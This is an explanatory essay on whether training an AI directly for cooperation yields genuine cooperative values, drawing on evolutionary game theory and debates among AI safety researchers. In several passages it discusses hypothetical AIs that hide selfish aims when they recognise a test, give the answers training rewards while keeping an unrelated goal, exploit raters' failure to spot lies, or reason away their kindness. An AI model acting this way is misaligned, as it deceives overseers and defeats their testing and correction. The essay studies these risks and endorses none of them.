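# Directly training cooperative behavior versus evolving it indirectly

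## Two ways to produce a cooperator

Cooperation means accepting a loss to benefit another party, or forgoing a gain that would harm them. Humans cooperate a great deal, mostly with relatives and friends but sometimes with strangers. Natural selection produced this behavior indirectly. It preserves heritable traits that lead to more offspring, and cooperative motives spread among human ancestors where they had that effect. Developers of artificial intelligence can train for cooperation directly by showing a system examples of cooperative behavior and rewarding it for producing more. Researchers disagree about whether direct training would produce a system that values cooperation, or one that behaves cooperatively in the situations its training covered and perhaps nowhere else.

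### The price of helping

Write c for what helping costs the helper and b for what the other party gains, with b larger than c. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, puts these two numbers into a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects, that is, declines to help. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player choosing the row receives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
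|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 3 | 0 |

Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting always earns one point more: 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. If both therefore defect, they get nothing, although they could have had 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes such dilemmas as a tension between individual and collective rationality. It distinguishes them from team games, where all agents receive the same reward. Teammates may still coordinate badly, but none of them gains by defecting.

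Harm to the helper matters in biology too, where the puzzle is why animals help others when doing so leaves them with fewer offspring. The spread of herding needs no special theory, because an animal that joins a herd lowers its own risk of being eaten and incidentally lowers everyone else's.

Suppose a fraction x of a population cooperates and everyone meets at random. Cooperators then receive an average payoff of 3x − 1, and defectors receive 3x. If higher payoffs mean more offspring, the cooperators' share shrinks every generation until none remain. Selection among individuals therefore lowers the population's average payoff, 2x, from nearly 2 when almost everyone cooperates to 0 when no one does.

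### Selection that favors cooperation without aiming at it

The calculation changes if meetings are not random. Let p be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and q the chance that a defector's partner does. Cooperators now average 3p − 1 and defectors 3q, so cooperators do better whenever p − q exceeds one third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* likewise explains, with different numbers, that costly helping can evolve in one-time meetings only if the recipients of help are themselves helpers more often than they would be by chance.

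Family is the most common source of that correlation. A gene that leads its bearer to help siblings will often be helping copies of itself. Biologists call this kin selection, and it requires that relatedness times b exceed c, a condition known as Hamilton's rule. Relatedness, r, is the probability that two animals share a gene by descent from a common ancestor. Full siblings have r = 1/2, so when b is 3 and c is 1, r times b is 1.5 and a gene for helping siblings can spread. A grandparent and grandchild have r = 1/4, which gives 0.75 and falls short. Cousins have r = 1/8, so b would have to be more than eight times c.

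The animal does not have to know any of this, or even be able to tell kin from non-kin. Where relatives live close together, a disposition to help whoever is nearby is enough. Many birds feed whatever young they find in their nest, which works well unless a cuckoo has laid an egg there.

Reciprocity can support helping between unrelated animals that meet repeatedly. Take a player who cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move (tit-for-tat), and let w be the probability that another round follows the present one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). Two tit-for-tat players collect b − c in every round, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A permanent defector who meets one of them collects b once and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat does better against its own kind if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, and this simplifies to w > c/b. Here the threshold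 is one third. At w = 1/2, for instance, the reciprocators expect 4 points and the defector gets 3. (The condition only keeps defectors from invading; drift toward unconditional helping can still undo reciprocity from within.)

Vampire bats may be a real case of reciprocity. A bat dies if it goes without food for more than a couple of days. Bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for those that have not, and do so more readily for group members that recently did the same for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that clear animal examples are few, and that an animal that gets back more than it gave has made no sacrifice over its lifetime. Reputation, clustering in social networks and competition between groups can also favor cooperation, each under its own conditions.

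Indirect selection selects for some outcome other than cooperation itself, such as offspring, profit or a passed test, and cooperation spreads only where it improves that outcome. In biological evolution the outcome is the number of offspring, and helping spreads where relatedness or repeated meetings cause it to increase that number.

### The reason for a trait and the motive for an act

Evolved kindness is not necessarily self-interest in disguise, because why a behavior exists and how it works are separate questions. *Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences* calls answers to the first question ultimate explanations and answers to the second proximate explanations, and a full account of a behavior needs both.

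Parental love evolved because children who receive good care survive and have children, but a parent's motive is usually concern for the child, not for gene counts. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argues that if good care raises the number of surviving offspring, parents who really care will leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. Selection purely for reproductive success can therefore favor a motive that has nothing to do with reproduction. Evolution sets up a learner and its rewards, and the learner develops the motive within its lifetime rather than inheriting it ready-made. Engineers call this arrangement bi-level optimization.

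Once such a motive exists, it can operate even where the reason for it is absent. Adoptive parents, for example, are generally unrelated to the children they raise and can expect little in return, so adoption makes no sense as a reproductive strategy.

Something similar may explain generosity toward strangers. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive*, start from the traveler who tips a waiter in a city she will never visit again. They point out that people can almost never be certain a meeting is the last one, and that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that a lasting relationship means ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner. Cooperating in a single meeting loses 1 point. Defecting throughout a lasting relationship earns 3 points, where cooperating would have earned 20. On those assumptions, cooperating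 has the higher expected payoff when the chance of a lasting relationship exceeds one in eighteen.

In Krasnow and Delton's simulations, selection for reciprocity produced agents that cooperated with partners they would never see again, and did so in the vast majority of parameter settings tried. Other researchers take such generosity in humans as evidence for selection between groups, and the dispute is still open. The simulations show that a score that rewards only repaid favors can produce agents that also do unrepaid ones. They do not settle the agents' motive, because playing it safe and liking to help people can lead to the same behavior.

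### Intrinsic and instrumental cooperation

An intrinsic cooperative value is a disposition to cooperate, or to care about others, that does not depend on expecting something in return. Instrumental cooperation serves some other goal and continues only as long as it serves that goal. An intrinsic cooperator may well stop helping a partner who cheats.

In the repeated game with w = 0.9, a pairing lasts ten rounds on average. Suppose an instrumental cooperator and an intrinsic cooperator both cooperate in every round and earn the same score. An observer with a complete record of their moves could not tell them apart, and a selection process that acted on their scores would not favor either one. If the partner then announces that the current round is the last, the instrumental player defects and earns 3, while the intrinsic player cooperates and earns 2. Their behavior would also differ if the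 partner lost the power to retaliate or if they could cheat without anyone noticing.

A further worry with AI systems is that an instrumental cooperator might recognize the test. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich consider a system that already has some selfish aims, understands the criteria by which people select it, and hides those aims because it foresees that showing them would count against it. They agree that such a system would be expected to do this, but object that the story assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. This is a fair reply to someone who offers deception as the origin of selfish aims, but it is less help to a tester who faces a finished system and does not know whether it has such aims.

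A system might also have neither a value nor a plan, only habits that make it cooperate in situations like those it was trained on. It would then be hard to predict whether the system would cooperate in an unfamiliar situation.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers build current models in four stages, though they often mix and repeat the later ones.

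The network is first pretrained to predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and its score improves as it gives a higher probability to what actually came next. Gradient descent calculates which direction to nudge each parameter to improve the score, then changes all the parameters at once. Cooperation is a by-product at this stage. The text contains treaties, letters of condolence and blackmail notes, and predicting any of them accurately improves the score. The pretrained network can therefore imitate a generous character or a swindler, depending on how the text it is given begins.

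In the next stage, the developers train the network on demonstrations. People, or another model, write good replies to sample requests, and the network learns to predict those replies by the same method as before. If the replies are honest and considerate toward others, the training now targets cooperative behavior.

The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, as Du and colleagues describe it, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent tries to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that gives the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text.

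In RLHF, the model writes two replies to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice. In the usual formula, a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are their scores. Equal scores give each reply a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73 percent. The developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This still targets cooperation insofar as raters prefer cooperative replies, but it directly increases predicted approval, which matches cooperation only where the raters judge correctly.

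The fourth stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model works on a task whose result a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or software with a set of tests, and the reward depends only on that result. Suppose a coding agent shares a machine with other users. If the tests pass, the reward is 1 whether the agent leaves the other users enough computing time or crowds them out. Cooperation is again a by-product, and training strengthens it only where it helps to pass the tests. Developers can make cooperation partly a target again by adding a penalty for crowding others out.

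### What the score measures

Direct training uses demonstrations or rewards that target cooperative behavior itself. Training on demonstrations and RLHF can both be direct, but pretraining and purely outcome-based learning cannot. Purely outcome-based learning reinforces cooperation only when it helps produce the rewarded outcome, much as natural selection favored cooperation only when it increased fitness.

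So the distinction between direct and indirect is different from the distinction between machines and animals. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will expose AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. He relies on a minimal definition of natural selection: individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets these conditions. Many breeds are meek because breeders wanted meek dogs and chose which ones had puppies, while other breeds are vicious because their breeders wanted that. Predicting the traits therefore requires knowing who or what sets the criterion for selection. Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI systems to dogs because people decide which systems get built and released, but they add that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe.

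A breeder who picks the gentlest puppy and a rater who picks the more considerate reply both select on behavior, without observing the motive behind it. Direct training removes the requirement that cooperation increase the number of offspring before it can spread, but it does not settle what goes on inside the animal or network that is selected. Rewarding cooperative behavior directly might produce an intrinsic cooperative value, or only cooperative behavior within the training distribution, the range of situations met in training. It is also unclear whether an indirect route would do any better.

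There are four main views on whether to train cooperation directly or evolve it indirectly. One is that human kindness is genuine because evolution produced it indirectly, so rewarding cooperative behavior directly risks producing the behavior without the kindness. A second is that training can produce values that evolution could not, because developers can reinforce cooperative acts themselves, while evolution selected only for reproductive success. A third is that directness matters little and the outcome depends entirely on the reward function, the rule that determines which events count as rewarding for the learner. The fourth is that a system should learn cooperation among many other agents, whose responses give helping and cheating consequences.

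## The view that evolution's indirect route made human kindness genuine

Humans may have become kind because of particular features of evolution that AI training does not share. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued this in detail in 2022. He was responding to the hopeful idea that a young mind might usually come to care about other agents if it grows up among them and gains by treating them well. People seem able to spot cheats and false friends, and ruthless people have not taken over the human population, which suggests that really caring about others benefits the person who cares.

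Soares expects the hope to fail, for four reasons. Our ancestors could have gained the benefits of kindness through other traits. The kindness they did evolve is full of accidental detail. A different kind of mind would respond differently to the same rewards. And a mind that examines its own motives may reject the ones it only partly holds.

### Other ways to be a good ally

Soares supposes that kind people had more children than their less kind siblings because others trusted them and allied with them more readily. But an agent can earn trust without caring about anyone. It might keep a long record of honest dealing, or let potential partners inspect its reasoning. Two agents might also merge, so that no separate interests remain. Humans can hardly inspect each other's reasoning or merge, but software may be able to. If two trading programs can read each other's code and confirm that neither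 will cheat, they can do business without goodwill.

An agent can be trustworthy without being kind, though it is hard to say how often training would produce such an agent. A developer can reward an agent for being considerate to people who have nothing to trade. That removes the commercial motive, but the agent might still be considerate only because it earns reward.

Even minds that take on other people's goals can differ in how much weight they give those goals, how long they stay patient with someone who cheats, and what they count as cheating. Soares thinks a mind that differed from humans in these ways would often be something no human would call nice. Power, for example, corrupts people in ways that other people have learned to expect. A slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI, and nobody would have known to guard against it.

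Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the many separate causes proposed for human kindness. He asks only whether an AI would care a tiny amount about weaker beings, enough to spare them when doing so takes few resources. Humans kill cows for food, yet he thinks they would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak creatures. Pessimists attribute this kindness to causes such as the need to trade favors and the use of empathy to understand others. Christiano replies that if so many things make humans kinder, other minds will probably have some such features of their own.

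How likely another mind is to be kind depends on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose ten features matter, and another mind has each with a probability of one half, independently of the rest. If any one feature is enough to produce a little kindness, 1,023 in 1,024 such minds have some, but if kindness requires all ten, only one in 1,024 does.

Christiano treats the features as additive. Soares thinks that the kindness people would want is a narrow target, because an AI could care about humans in ways that ruin them, such as granting wishes to people too immature to choose well. During their exchange, Soares conceded that an AI might keep existing humans around and reshape them to its own taste rather than kill them, and thought Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. Nobody can estimate the real probabilities with only one intelligent species to observe.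 Whatever they are, the trace of kindness that Christiano discusses would be far too little in a system that people had to trust with power.

Some readers objected when Soares called niceness unnatural. They said kindness occurs often and reliably in nature, so "contingent" would be the better word. The choice matters in practice because a trait that depends on certain conditions might appear again if someone supplies them. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, have since used the word themselves in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe friendship there as a distant echo of the need for tribal allies. They think evolution took shortcuts that blurred friendship, romance and love of family into a general goodwill.

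### Why a small genome might favor real friends

Yudkowsky and Soares explain one such shortcut in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A false friend can look good too, but he has to know when betrayal is safe, which depends on who is watching, who will hear of it later, and how the victim's brothers will react. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to such situations, and early humans were not clever enough to work them all out. Making people really like their friends took much less genetic information. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns in a network, so a network has far more room for such a guide.

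Suppose people face 100 kinds of situation. Honesty earns the most points in 95 of them, and a lie earns one extra point in each of the other five, so someone who is always honest forgoes 5 points. If the genes for each exception lower a person's score by 2 points, because they take up room that something else could use, all five lower it by 10, and the always-honest person scores higher. If each exception lowers the score by only a tenth of a point, the total loss is half a point, and the occasional liar scores higher.

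However, a small genome could also build a mind that wants its own advantage and learns from experience when lying is safe, without encoding those exceptions itself. The genome's small size therefore cannot explain real friendship by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to tell when honesty was not to their advantage.

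Christiano doubts most of the case but finds a version of this point compelling. Evolution formed human social motives while humans were still bad at calculating, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He adds that further training would erode kindness only if kindness lowered the AI's score.

That condition matters a lot in direct training. If raters reward honesty in all 100 situations, learning the five lies does not raise the score, however much capacity the network has. But if the raters miss the lies in those five situations and prefer the liar's answers, lying does raise the score. A network's extra capacity is therefore dangerous mainly where some bad behavior still raises the score.

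Small genomes do not always produce friendly animals. Lions routinely kill other lions' cubs so that they can have more of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this case themselves, and they do not think evolution would produce human values again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish. They suspect that biologists are still missing at least one vital cause. So they would not expect to get kind AIs by raising them in imitation tribes either. They credit human kindness to one particular history, not to indirect selection in general.

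Yudkowsky and Soares are equally doubtful about imitation. A language model can predict what people say about betraying a friend without being anyone's friend, just as someone can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk. This is a good objection to relying on pretraining, where the score depends only on prediction. The comparison fits later stages of training less well, because they change how the model itself tends to act. Yudkowsky and Soares picture the language models of 2024 as enormous collections of relatively shallow patterns. If that is right, a model could easily talk in a friendly way without being friendly. But they call this picture a "wild guess", and by August 2025 they thought newer models were somewhat less shallow.

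### Caring about a child or about feeling better

Even if evolution had to find a short solution, that solution might not have been real concern for others. Philosophers call a desire ultimate, rather than instrumental, if it does not merely serve another desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a debate between altruists, who hold that people sometimes have ultimate desires for someone else's well-being, and hedonists, who hold that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and help others as a means to those.

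Elliott Sober holds that parents who really care leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. In *Unto Others* (1998), he and David Sloan Wilson make a related case against hedonism, arguing that selection should favor whatever motive most reliably makes parents help. They see no reason to think that an altruistic motive would have been less available to evolution or would have used more energy, which leaves reliability as the deciding factor. The philosopher Stephen Stich examines their four arguments about reliability in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006) and finds only one of them strong.

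One kind of hedonistic parent helps a child only if believing that the child needs help causes the parent distress, and the parent also believes that helping will end it. An altruistic parent needs neither the distress nor the belief about ending it. Sober and Wilson point out that if the distress failed to occur in one case out of 20, the hedonist would neglect the child in that case. The distress and pleasure must also be strong enough. For example, a thriving child has to please the parent more than chocolate ice cream does, which may require fine tuning.

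Stich replies that fear has the same structure. Evolution could have given animals an ultimate desire to take cover in danger, but it gave them an emotion instead, and made that emotion far stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of a stubbed toe. Sober and Wilson do not show that parental care is different. An altruistic parent has other desires, so concern for the child must also be strong enough to outweigh those.

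Sober and Wilson also think that two motives are more reliable than one. If concern for the child and the wish to feel better each fail one time in ten, independently, both fail only one time in a hundred. But a backup takes resources to build and maintain, and evolution often does without one, as with the human heart and liver.

Stich takes their remaining argument much more seriously. A hedonistic parent helps because he believes that helping will make him feel better, and evidence can overturn that belief. If he gets up every night for a sick child and never feels any better for it, he may conclude that helping does not relieve his distress, and his desire to help may fade. An altruistic parent does not face this risk, because he was never helping for the sake of relief.

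But some mental states that guide behavior hardly respond to evidence. People who adopt a mistaken theory of their own language's grammar go on speaking as before. Some psychologists think children's earliest assumptions about physical objects likewise persist after the children learn better physics. If the parent's belief that helping brings relief is fixed in this way, it will persist even when helping brings no relief, and the hedonist will be as dependable as the altruist. Stich claims only that selection for reliable care leaves this possibility open, not that parents are really like this.

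His reply works better for some hedonists than for others. Suppose a drug would remove a mother's distress. If she already feels bad and has a fixed belief that helping will stop the feeling, she can still learn that the drug stops it faster. If her fixed belief is instead that she will feel bad unless she helps, she won't expect the drug to work as long as that belief guides her. Evolution would have had to fix the second belief for a hedonistic mother to help as reliably as an altruistic one.

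If Sober and Wilson are right, training that rewards reliable helping should favor direct concern for others over self-interested motives that sometimes fail to produce help, provided that the training includes situations where those motives fail. Stich's reply also applies to training, since a network might help reliably because of a fixed link between helping and some other goal. The dispute bears on whether human love is what it seems, but it gives little reason to think that direct training must produce something less genuine.

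The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think that a desire's origin matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count a desire for another's well-being as "classical" altruism only if it did not come from a mechanism that evolved purely for its owner's benefit. Learning from reward is such a mechanism. People who came to care about others because caring brought rewards would be "non-classical" altruists, and a machine that learned to care in the same way presumably would be too. Piccinini and Schulz still call this altruism. Children learn much of their kindness through praise and punishment, so a rule that excluded learned caring would also exclude a lot of human kindness.

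### The same rewards in a different kind of mind

Humans may understand other people with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain could easily set off pain of one's own. An AI might represent people separately from itself, and might have nothing that works like human pain. The rewards that teach a child compassion could then teach the AI only to predict or manage people. Soares offers this theory of empathy as one example of how a detail of a mind's construction could change what the mind learns from the same incentives, but his case does not depend on it.

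Researchers who replied to him agreed that such details matter, but some saw them as design requirements. If empathy depends on using the same machinery for oneself and for others, developers can try to build AIs that work this way, without DNA or slow neurons. Training might produce this without special effort, because reusing one model for both purposes is a shortcut, and machine learning tends to find shortcuts.

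Nobody yet knows in enough detail how humans' inborn social drives work. A researcher who spends most of his time on that question replied that copying the drives exactly would be a very bad plan, since they may depend on having a human body and growing up at human speed in a human family. He hopes to understand them well enough to adapt them, and he agrees with Soares that a blind, evolution-like search for kind AIs is a bad idea.

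He also objected that evolution is the wrong process to argue about. Shard theorists, who study how rewards build up values in a learner, argue from what happens within one person's lifetime. Experience changes a child's brain somewhat as training changes a network, and evolution supplied only the starting point. Under that comparison, the small size of the genome does not count directly against training. But the starting point still matters, because a child is born with drives that make some social events feel good and others bad, while a network has no such drives unless its developers build in a substitute.

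### Kindness under reflection

Even if training does produce some kindness, Soares worries that the AI will later reason it away. He imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but favors ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory in general. Once it notices the conflict, it might revise its view of game theory, or it might decide that the theory is right and replace its kindness with some other tool that serves the same purpose.

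An AI trained directly to be kind might be kind only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. People are similarly inconsistent. Most would rush to save a child drowning in front of them but do much less for children far away. Different minds might resolve this inconsistency in different ways, either by caring more about distant people or by caring less about those nearby.

Reflection can also improve a character. Soares describes someone who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and who eventually stops because of the doubt, even though it was the weaker motive. Small differences in how two minds resolve their inner conflicts can therefore lead to large differences in what they end up wanting, so a kindness that starts out close to human kindness may not stay close.

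An agent that already values other people's welfare, and approves of valuing it, has a reason to avoid conclusions that would destroy that value. It could reject the ruthless strategy, much as a parent would refuse a pill that would end her love for her child. The danger is greater earlier, when the AI has acquired some kindness but does not yet approve of it. The critic who raised this point against Soares accepted that a value would probably be hard to preserve through that stage.

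A motive might last if, like Stich's fixed beliefs, ordinary reasoning cannot dislodge it. An AI that could edit its own parameters or train its own successor could bypass that protection by means human parents have never had.

Evolved kindness is also vulnerable. As Soares notes, people have argued themselves into nihilism with a few philosophy books, even though they could not rewrite their own brains. An indirect origin would protect kindness only if it built the motive more firmly into the mind, and neither Soares nor his critics measure whether it does.

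## The view that training can reach values evolution could not

Natural selection long favored people who passed on more of their genes, yet very few people try to pass on as many as they can. A man who wanted that above all else could donate sperm to every clinic that would take it, and hardly anyone does. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that rewarding an AI for cooperation might also produce a mind that wants something other than cooperation.

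The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that the warning relies on the wrong comparison. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of what people can.) Evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding but never acted on their values directly, whereas gradient descent changes the parameters that produce a network's decisions. Pope therefore thinks training an AI is more like a person's upbringing than like human evolution.

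### Upbringing as the better comparison

Suppose you know how a woman's brain learns (L), what it finds rewarding (R) and what surroundings she grew up in (S). Pope's claim is that her species' evolutionary history (E) then adds no information about her values (V):

P(V | L, R, S, E) = P(V | L, R, S)

Similarly, if you have the recipe, ingredients and oven temperature for a cake, it makes no difference who wrote the recipe.

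The equation only helps someone who knows L and R. Nobody has a full list of human drives, so evolution can still help to explain people, just as a baker with half a recipe might learn something from hearing that its author was diabetic. Evolution has less to add about an AI, because the developers chose the learning rule and the rewards.

Pope also prefers human upbringing because there is much more of it to study. Billions of people have grown up with slightly different brains in different surroundings, while the human species evolved only once, under pressures that researchers can only guess at. Both brains and large networks have far more adjustable parts than a genome. What people come to value usually has a lot to do with what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving her enormous power would change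 that.

One reader of Pope's essay objected to that last step, arguing that all humans are about equally capable, so their upbringing shows little about what happens to values when a mind becomes vastly more capable. The reader added that evolution at least covers a wide range of capability, from insects to people.

In forecasting an AI's values, Pope gave roughly 60 percent of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4 percent to human evolution and 36 percent to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and machine learning experiments. He said he had not thought very deeply about the numbers. He later noted that his weights had shifted "quite a lot" toward current machine learning results, but he gave no new figures.

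Another reader took the 4 percent as the share of human values that comes from evolution, and asked whether an intelligent snake raised among people would have values that were 96 percent human. Pope replied that the numbers measure the strength of evidence, not where human values come from. He said the snake's brain would find different things rewarding, so it would probably learn very different values from the same experiences. This answer is sensible, but it limits what we can conclude about AI from the comparison with upbringing, since an AI has no human drives either.

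### The concept our ancestors lacked

Pope argues that people are indifferent to genetic fitness because no ancestral human had the concept, so none could have valued it. Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, gave Pope this reasoning. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness cannot come to value it. This explanation does not assume that rewards generally fail to produce the intended values.

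Selection also requires differences that already exist in a population. Suppose half the people in a population love babies and have three children each, the other half have one each, and children take after their parents. The share who love babies rises from one half to three quarters in one generation. If nobody values genetic fitness, selection cannot make that value more common, however many children a person who held it would have had.

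A genome could in principle have built the concept in, but it would have needed to encode a full model of heredity, since nothing our ancestors saw or heard revealed that DNA exists. A liking for food requires much less encoding, because we get the idea of food from experience. Our ancestors did have ideas of children, family and descendants, and many people care deeply about those. One of Pope's readers said he had left this concern for lineage unexplained, but it fits his account fairly well.

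If Pope is right, humans would have ended up indifferent to genetic fitness even if rewards reliably taught people to value things they could already think about. Evolution's failure to make humans value fitness is then little reason to expect training to fail, but it is also no reason to expect training to succeed, because a learner may have a concept and not care about it.

Pope gives the example of a button that would flood your brain with reward and kill someone in your family. Most people would not press it, even though they understand what it offers. Pope concludes that humans do not maximize their rewards, and that in new situations they keep acting on values they learned earlier. This is encouraging if training has already produced a cooperative value, because the AI might keep it when cheating becomes more rewarding. But training might instead have produced some other value that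 happened to earn the same rewards, and the AI might keep that one just as firmly.

Language models at least already have a concept of cooperation. Human text is full of promises, favors and betrayals, and a model that has learned to predict it can hardly do so without representing what the people involved are doing. Researchers can also find some character traits inside these models. Qureshi summarizes work by the AI researcher Owain Evans and others that compares a model's internal activity on examples with and without a trait such as maliciousness. The comparison gives researchers a way to strengthen or weaken the trait. This controls some of the model's behavior but does not capture everything the model associates with evil.

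### Frequent feedback and distant goals

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who later wrote with Pope, argued in the discussion of his essay that genetic fitness is a bad thing to teach because the result arrives so late, often after the learner has died. Food, friendship and revenge bring feedback many times within one life. Someone who eats three meals a day gets feedback on food about 22,000 times in twenty years. Belrose thinks this is why evolution produced values that are easy to learn, and she takes that as a sign that teaching values to an AI should be easy too.

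Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same facts. He argued that evolution succeeded at an easier task. Making people pursue fitness itself was too hard, so they evolved a sex drive and a sweet tooth, which worked well enough until contraception and processed food arrived. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, and no failed attempt was likely to cause a global catastrophe, but developers of a very powerful AI may have neither advantage.

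The same trade-off arises in training for cooperation. A rater can see in seconds whether a reply is polite and offers to share, but usually never finds out whether it left the other party better off a year later, which matters more. Training will therefore tend to teach the parts of cooperation that raters can see first.

Dai also asked how frequent feedback could explain why the philosopher Nick Bostrom cares about the very long-term future. Belrose answered that people needed thousands of years of cultural development even to form the idea of a long future they might affect. An AI can skip that wait by imitating the human reasoning that leads to such concerns. It seems right that an AI could acquire the reasoning this way, but that does not guarantee it will share the concern.

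### Raising a child and training a network

Belrose and Pope took the comparison with upbringing much further in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Parents have only crude tools, such as setting an example and using praise and punishment that happen to work on a child's inborn drives, yet most children turn out reasonably considerate. Developers can calculate how each parameter affects a network's score, choose everything the network reads, and repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point. Belrose and Pope argue that if parents' crude tools usually work on children, these more precise ones should work better on AI.

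Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, thinks this overstates parents' influence. Byrnes, who studies human drives, believes that people are kind mostly because of inborn drives and much less because of their parents' rewards and punishments. If so, the success of child-rearing shows little about what feedback can do to a mind without those drives.

Belrose and Pope wrote that for AIs "we are the innate reward system". Byrnes replies that RLHF does not reproduce innate drives. A reward model learns adults' preferences, which are a late product of those drives. An adult's sense of humor, for example, is quite different from whatever makes a baby laugh. But he leaves open whether adult preferences would be good enough, and they might be. A parent has to start from an infant's drives and wait twenty years for considerate judgment, whereas a developer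 can reward agreement with considerate adults from the start. Such training would need its own defense, though, because ordinary childhood is not a close precedent for it.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that precision also carries a risk, because an AI whose desires fit its reward function too closely will exploit the function's errors, such as the raters' failure to notice certain lies.

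Belrose and Pope expect training to remove hidden hostile plans, because it can repurpose the parts of a network that do the plotting to improve the score. This is plausible for a plan that takes up capacity and contributes nothing. But Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, objects that an AI with a goal unrelated to human welfare may understand that it has to score well for now. That goal then leads it to give the right answers, and training makes it better at giving them without changing the goal.

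Belrose and Pope also argue that human values must be fairly simple, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Science can grow far more complicated because each specialist needs to learn only part of it. They think an AI could learn morality before it becomes powerful, and would then want to help people keep it moral. Samin accepts that a smart AI will easily learn what people value, but denies that this knowledge would make it care about those values. The example of swindlers supports him, since they understand trust well and still abuse it.

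### Judging an act and carrying it out

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good aims will. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so an AI's good judgment should hold up in new situations at least as well as its skill.

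Part of Millidge's evidence comes from the reward models used in RLHF. These are often small additions to a language model, sometimes only one layer that computes a weighted sum of numbers the model has already produced. If such a small addition can predict human preferences, the language model must already have computed most of what the prediction requires. Millidge also compares judging with checking a proof, which is often far easier than finding one. Confirming that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication, whereas finding those factors by trying each prime number in turn takes 24 divisions.

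Checking whether an act is cooperative can be much harder than checking a multiplication. Suppose an AI drafts a fishing agreement for four villages. A language model can easily tell that sharing the catch fairly is better than letting one village starve, but it may not notice that the proposed quotas will starve one village in a dry year. Samin makes the general point that a model can judge consequences described to it, but working out all the consequences of a very clever plan takes intelligence as well as good values.

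Millidge adds that a judge in doubt can assume an outcome is bad. This works well where doing nothing is safe, but in cooperation, refusing to help also harms others. Millidge's comparison with young children, who know what they want long before they can get it, also fits cooperation poorly, because what children clearly want can be selfish, such as keeping all the toys.

Millidge acknowledges that people still have to decide which values an AI should have, that he doesn't fully understand how to instill them in systems that act from learned habit, and that an AI trained hard against a reward model may find that model's weak points. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* denies that misunderstanding is the main danger. It argues that an AI may know exactly what its supervisors want and still fail to act on it outside training. Millidge's argument therefore gives some reason to think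 developers can build a good judge of cooperation, but much less reason to think an agent trained to please that judge will be cooperative.

### Helping those who cannot repay

Evolution could select for ordinary cooperation because our ancestors understood what it meant to share meat or break a promise. The missing-concept explanation therefore gives training no special advantage in teaching ordinary cooperation. Training's advantage is that developers can choose which cooperative acts to reinforce. They can directly reward kindness to strangers who will never return it, whereas evolution could produce such kindness only as a side effect of something that increased reproductive fitness.

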